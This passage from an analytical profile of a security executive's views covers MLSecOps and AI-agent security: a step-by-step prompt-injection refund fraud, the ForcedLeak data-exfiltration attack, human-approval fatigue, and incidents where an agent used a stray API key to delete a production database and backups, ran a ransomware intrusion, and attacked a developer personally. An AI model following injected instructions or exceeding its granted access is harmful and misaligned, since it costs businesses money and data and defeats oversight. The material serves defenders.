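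Both sides are partly right about leaks of private data. On The (Security) Balancing Act, Kelley asked Raiford whether companies could use data loss prevention software, which stops sensitive information from leaving a network, on the output of language models. Raiford recommended filtering the output and auditing the system regularly, and thought companies should extend the measures they already use. Semenova gave the example of a chatbot that advises employees on their pay. If it can read everyone's records, an employee can ask what the chief information officer will earn next month. An ordinary database can limit employees to their own rows, and a programmer can apply much the same access control to the chatbot by giving it only the records that the person asking is allowed to see.

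It doesn't work if the salaries were in the model's training data, because the model may have memorised them and has no record of who may see what. Kelley told her guests that models memorise about 30% of their training data. She gave no source, and the figure seems far too high as a general rule. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2022 that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. But even 1% of a large dataset is a lot of text, and a company can't simply delete one person's details from a finished model as it would from a database. Dealing with that takes some knowledge of how training works, which Kelley wants security teams to acquire.

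The term has spread beyond the company that promoted it. ISC2's article defines MLSecOps in almost the same words that Ian Swanson, Protect AI's co-founder and chief executive, used in Snyk's *The Five Pillars of MLSecOps with Ian Swanson*. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a practical guide for data scientists and engineers as well as security staff. The Cloud Security Alliance's DevSecOps working group has also taken up the subject, which suggests that its members see MLSecOps as an extension of their existing work. None of this proves that MLSecOps makes companies safer. Google's hosts also asked Kelley, "What gets better when you do it?", and her column gives no figures that would answer the question.

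Kelley asked her guests whether companies would need new tools, new training or even a chief AI security officer to secure AI. Raiford thought some companies could give the work to their existing security team and others would need a separate one. Linthicum estimated that securing AI costs twice as much as securing traditional systems, so a company with a security budget of $10 million would need $20 million. He said the estimate came from his own modelling but didn't explain the method. If most of MLSecOps is existing practice, as ISC2's article suggests, his figure is probably too high for a company that already has good DevSecOps.

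How much a company needs MLSecOps as a separate discipline also depends on whether it trains its own models. Kelley has said that MLSecOps covers generative AI, because generative AI is a branch of machine learning. But a company that rents a language model through an API can't inspect the training data or supervise the training. It can control which supplier it uses, what data it gives the model, and what the model can access, and existing security practice already covers much of that. A bank that builds its own fraud model has far more use for a separate discipline than an office that adds a rented chatbot to its website.

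## AI agents, delegated authority and human responsibility

In 2025 Kelley's main subject shifted from how companies build models to what they allow models to do. She wrote for SC Media about general AI risk in January 2024 and about MLSecOps a year later, but her columns of November 2025 and March 2026 were about agents. In February 2025, while still at Protect AI, she warned in Help Net Security's *Is Agentic AI too smart for your own good?* that attackers could use agents to map a network and probe it for weaknesses without constant human direction.

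Her audience was also turning to agents. According to Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026*, 24% of organisations had agents in production at the end of 2025, and 50% were piloting them.

### Employees, interns and software

In Sanchez's paraphrase, Kelley described an agent at the RSAC virtual seminar in April 2026 as a system that can plan and act on a company's behalf, much as an employee would. *A proactive approach to Agentic AI security*, Kelley's November 2025 column for SC Media, more technically calls agents "custom software components" that work with language models, data stores and office tools. The software gathers information, the language model interprets the goal and chooses an action, and the software carries it out. Stored notes let the system use earlier results in later decisions.

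Kelley often compares agents to interns. In her AI Council abstract, she advises people not to give an agent their credentials, payment data and production access "without understanding the risk" if they wouldn't give them to an intern. In her keynote abstract for the SANS Institute, the intern gets a credit card, API keys and permission to make decisions. The comparison is common. Cisco Talos' *Agentic AI security* makes the same point about a new employee and the keys to a company's data.

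Comparing an AI agent to an intern is useful as a warning about access, because a company bears the consequences of lending out its authority, but it is less useful as a guide to how agents behave. An intern who had just refunded forty customers in a row would probably ask whether something was wrong. USDM's *Agents Without Owners*, a consultancy's account of RSA Conference 2026, reports other speakers' concern that agents lack this instinct to pause.

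Desai (2026) argues that ordinary software design, particularly the division between clients and servers, can restrain an AI agent more strongly than the law restrains a human agent. A shop can only tell an intern not to pay out more than $50, but its payment server can reject any larger payment an AI agent attempts.

### How an agent pays out money by mistake

Lee's announcement of Kelley's April 2026 SANS talk quotes her as saying, "A malformed AI prompt is like a misplaced comma in a legal contract." She said one such error could cost thousands in unnecessary refunds.

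Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers complaints and pays refunds. A manager instructs it to refund orders that arrived late or damaged and cost less than $50. The manager means the $50 limit to apply to every refund, but the instruction can also mean that the limit applies only to damaged orders. The agent follows the second reading and refunds a $900 laptop that came a day late. If a storm has delayed a thousand parcels, the agent may refund all of them, whatever their price, before anyone checks.

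A dishonest customer can get the same result even if the manager's instruction is perfectly clear:

1. The customer fills in the complaint form and adds a line stating that a manager has already approved a full refund.
2. The agent's software combines the shop's instructions, the order record and the complaint into one long text and sends it to the language model.
3. The model takes the added line for a real approval and answers with a request to refund $900.
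4. The software sends that request to the payment system with the agent's own key.
5. The payment system recognises the key and pays.

Nobody has stolen a password, and the agent has used only the access that the shop gave it.

Kelley explained the third step in Alice's *Your LLM Has No Idea What It's Doing*, a podcast recorded shortly before RSA Conference 2026. Security engineers have long kept a system's instructions apart from the data users enter. A language model receives both in its context window, the text it works from. Kelley concluded that creating reliable controls inside the model is "basically impossible", so companies should put them in the software around it.

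Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over a user's, which stops many attacks. But Kelley argues that this defense is not fully reliable, because a malicious prompt that has failed a thousand times can still succeed on the next attempt. A shop can accept that risk if the worst outcome is a rude reply, but not if the model can make payments.

### Access, approval and logs

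Kelley gives her most specific advice on agents in her November column. She tells companies to write down what each agent may and may not do, and to apply least privilege. She wants a person to approve any "high-impact or irreversible actions", such as financial transfers, legal filings, HR changes and security modifications. She also recommends tamper-resistant logs, continuous monitoring and a regular inventory of agents, including those that come inside other companies' products.

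In the refund case, a limit on access would apply at the fifth step. The agent needs the power to pay because its job is to pay refunds, but the shop can make the payment system reject any refund over $50, send money only to the card that paid for the order, and stop when the day's total reaches $2,000. Neither the ambiguous instruction nor the forged approval could then lead to a $900 refund, though a customer could still cheat the shop out of $50.

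The shop would hold larger refunds between the fourth and fifth steps until an employee had checked and approved them. Kelley's rule needs a threshold here because every refund is a financial transfer. If the agent handled 2,000 refunds a day and each check took a minute, checking them all would take more than 33 hours of staff time a day. If only 2% of refunds were above the threshold, the checks would take 40 minutes. The employee would also need to see the customer's original message, since the agent's summary might repeat the claim that a manager had approved the refund.

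Logs help mainly after the refunds have been paid. They let the shop find every refund that followed from the same mistake, and tell a badly written instruction from a fraud. An alert on the running total of refunds could stop the losses sooner, but the shop has to know what total is normal. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, reports that many companies don't have such a baseline. Refunds are an easy case because the shop has years of records from human staff, whereas an agent with a new and varied job has no such history.

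Some of the advice in articles that quote Kelley comes from other speakers. In Sanchez's article, Ken Huang, who co-wrote a book on securing agents, recommends writing each agent a job description. In the Help Net Security article, Yonatan Striem-Amit of the security company 7AI advises builders to manage permissions outside the language model and to let agents choose only from a vetted set of operations. His advice is more precise than Kelley's and came a year before her podcast with Alice.

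### Incidents that test the advice

An accident on April 24, 2026 supports Kelley's advice on access but also exposes a gap in the intern comparison, in which an employer hands over the keys. According to Wilk Auslander's *Nine Seconds*, an agent met a routine obstacle, found an API key in a configuration file and used it to enter a cloud platform. It then deleted a company's production database and all the backups in nine seconds. A company therefore has to decide what access to give an agent, limit what each key can do and remove stray keys from any files the agent can read.

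Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds. A person could have prevented the loss only if the cloud platform had required separate approval for any deletion. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, similarly advises its staff to keep access tight, and warns that someone who tries to stop an agent may be too late to do more than contain the damage.

Kelley's example was ForcedLeak, an attack that Noma's researchers demonstrated on Salesforce's agents. They hid instructions in a web form, and an agent that processed the form put customer data into a request to an outside website. Salesforce's security settings still listed that site as trusted because the company had once owned its address, but the registration had lapsed and a Noma researcher had bought it. Kelley told Alice's host that the hidden instructions would have worked without the outdated setting, but that the data got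 out only because of it. She argued from this case that agents will expose old security failings. The case supports her argument well, although it comes from her employer.

Kelley's advice to keep an approved list of tool sources would have protected companies less against the July 2025 compromise of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, than limits on what the assistant could delete or run. According to AI Cyber's *Winter 2026 Issue* (2026), an official update to its extension for a popular code editor reportedly contained a malicious prompt. A company that trusted only approved sources would still have installed the update.

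Government agencies, which unlike Kelley have no product to sell, now give much the same advice about access. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* covers a joint warning from agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and Potomac Officers Club notes that the American agency CISA and its allies are urging least privilege.

Many users have ignored such advice. S&P Global (2026) reports that thousands of people tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in the weeks before RSA Conference 2026, often with few or no security controls. *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents* (Jones, 2026) reports that companies also struggle to keep track of the accounts and keys that agents use. Saviynt's *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* found that 47% of 235 security leaders had seen agents behave in unintended or unauthorised ways, and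 only 5% were confident that they could contain a compromised agent. Saviynt sells identity management, so it benefits from such worries, but the result would be alarming even if the true figure were several times higher than 5%.

### Can people approve what agents do?

Human approval is the weakest of Kelley's three main controls when agents act quickly and often. Max Corbridge, a security specialist who builds open-source tools for agents, also recommends approval for irreversible actions, but he puts least privilege first. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), he concedes that requiring approval is contentious and doesn't scale. Palo Alto Networks' *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* describes staff who approve requests just to keep work moving, while the agent's access gradually grows.

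Data from coding agents fit that description. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who approve requests that often are likely to stop reading them. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems, which works only if problems develop slowly enough for them to intervene.

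Even a careful reviewer can accept a machine's wrong suggestion. Kelley mentioned research on this to Alice's host without naming a study. In one experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced graded about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. An employee who sees "refund recommended" beside a complaint is in a similar position.

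These findings support a version of Kelley's rule in which the company still asks for approval, but rarely, shows the reviewer the evidence before the agent's recommendation, and sets limits on the agent that apply even when the reviewer is wrong. Too much control is also a danger, as the title of Townsend (2026), *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, suggests, because an agent that needs approval for every action saves no work.

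### Who answers for the agent

In her March 2026 column, Kelley asked who is in charge when agents join the workforce. According to its one-line summary, what happens with AI "still rests with human beings". She took the same view earlier in the *Security* interview, where she called for openness about who remains accountable and said that AI should "amplify human judgment, not replace it".

Courts have begun to reach a similar answer for companies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) compares this with a chatbot that a user manipulated into selling a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The passenger could reasonably assume the chatbot spoke for the airline, but nobody could reasonably believe the $1 offer was real. By that reasoning, the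 online shop would struggle to recover a refund that its agent had promised an honest customer, but would have a much better case against the customer who forged an approval.

Inside a company, responsibility is harder to assign. The manager wrote the ambiguous sentence, an engineer connected the agent to the payment system, and the security team may not have known about either. On the Alice podcast, Kelley advised CISOs to go through each project with its owner, work out what the company would lose if the agent failed or somebody abused it, and bring executives a plan with a date. She thought this would persuade them better than a general complaint that AI is insecure. It also establishes who is responsible for the risk before anything goes wrong. But she admitted that staff now create too many new applications and agents every day for a security team to review one by one, so she emphasizes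 monitoring.

### AI as a defender's tool

Kelley wants security teams to use AI as well as restrain it. "If the attackers have these tools, we the defenders need to use these tools," she told CRN. She also said people should stay involved in the most important decisions. Two years earlier, she had told Silicon Republic that AI was well suited to finding anomalies in the huge logs that security teams collect. In the *Security* interview, she described agents that assist or replace the junior analysts who sort alerts, and experiments with agents that fix low-risk problems by themselves.

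Kelley's case is strongest where speed matters. In February 2025, she said that companies should prepare for attacks so fast that they require automated responses as well as human investigation. Salesforce's *Spy vs. Spy at Machine Speed* describes a later ransomware attack that supports her argument. In that case, documented by the security firm Sysdig, a person started the operation and an AI agent carried out the whole technical intrusion, from reconnaissance to encrypting and deleting databases.

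This is consistent with her rule about human approval if the company automates only actions it can undo. Software can cut a suspicious laptop off from the network in a second, and an employee can reconnect it an hour later. Deleting an account or wiping a server is harder to undo. Some fast defences also don't need AI. In an interview linked from CRN's article, the chief executive of ThreatLocker argued that "fighting AI with AI" is not a winning strategy. His company sells software that blocks any program the customer hasn't approved, however fast the attack is.

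### Where models get their ability

Kelley also told CRN that the term "artificial intelligence" misleads people into thinking that models become more intelligent on their own. She said models get much of their training from humans and learn from "data that was created by humans".

That describes the first stage of training better than the later ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for R1-Zero, an experimental model it released in January 2025, without first training it on worked solutions written by people. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Developers also train models on text from other models. More than half the training data for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in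 December 2024, was text that AI had generated or rewritten.

People still matter a great deal in both cases. DeepSeek started from a model trained on a huge amount of mostly human text, and its staff chose the problems and the scoring rules. So Kelley is right that models do not improve independently of people, but wrong if she means that they can learn only what people have written down. This matters for security because a model can discover by trial and error a way of reaching its goal that no human demonstrated, and inspecting the human data will not reveal it. Kelley has noticed how persistently agents pursue a goal.

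### Sentience and capability

In June 2023, CyberArk's host David Puner asked Kelley how close the world was to sentient AI. She said there were "a lot more steps" to go and that people don't fully understand their own intelligence. Nobody had a robot that could do the laundry, she said, and even picking up a glass takes complicated calculation. She said ChatGPT could pass the bar exam, but that this was not the same as "general sentience and intelligence". A couple of very serious researchers had started to worry, she added, but most scientists in the field were not concerned about "the general sentient AI".

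Her answer conflates sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, with capability, which is what a system can do. A system could be very capable, and dangerous, without feeling anything.

Some researchers held a similar view to Kelley's on AI sentience in 2023. That August, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assessed AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness and concluded that none was a strong candidate for being conscious, though they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. But not all researchers think sentient AI is far off. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, the median estimate was a 25% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100.

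Her account of the field was already out of date on capability. Three weeks before the podcast appeared, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement didn't mention sentience. Later that year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is far more than a couple of people, though it doesn't show that they are right.

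AI has also advanced much faster than her examples suggested. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems can solve research problems in mathematics, though these abilities don't establish whether the systems feel anything.

Kelley still rejected claims of sentience in 2026. She told Alice's host that people saw signs of self-awareness on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents had apparently invented a religion. To her, this looked like what a prediction machine trained on Reddit would produce. She gave the same explanation for the angry post an agent wrote after a software developer rejected its code, because she had read human posts that sounded just like it.

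This is a good reason not to treat such posts as evidence of feeling, though it doesn't prove that no AI system could have feelings. It also does little to make the behaviour less worrying. According to the podcast's host, the agent went on to attack the developer personally, and a personal attack can do harm whether or not anger is behind it.

In the *Security* interview, the November 2025 column and the Alice podcast, Kelley mostly names dangers to companies, such as data breaches, system outages and damage to their reputations. She doesn't discuss extinction or other catastrophic risks in any of the three. She returned to AI myths in an August 2026 podcast, but *Hype vs. Reality* (Alger, 2026) lists only the topics discussed.
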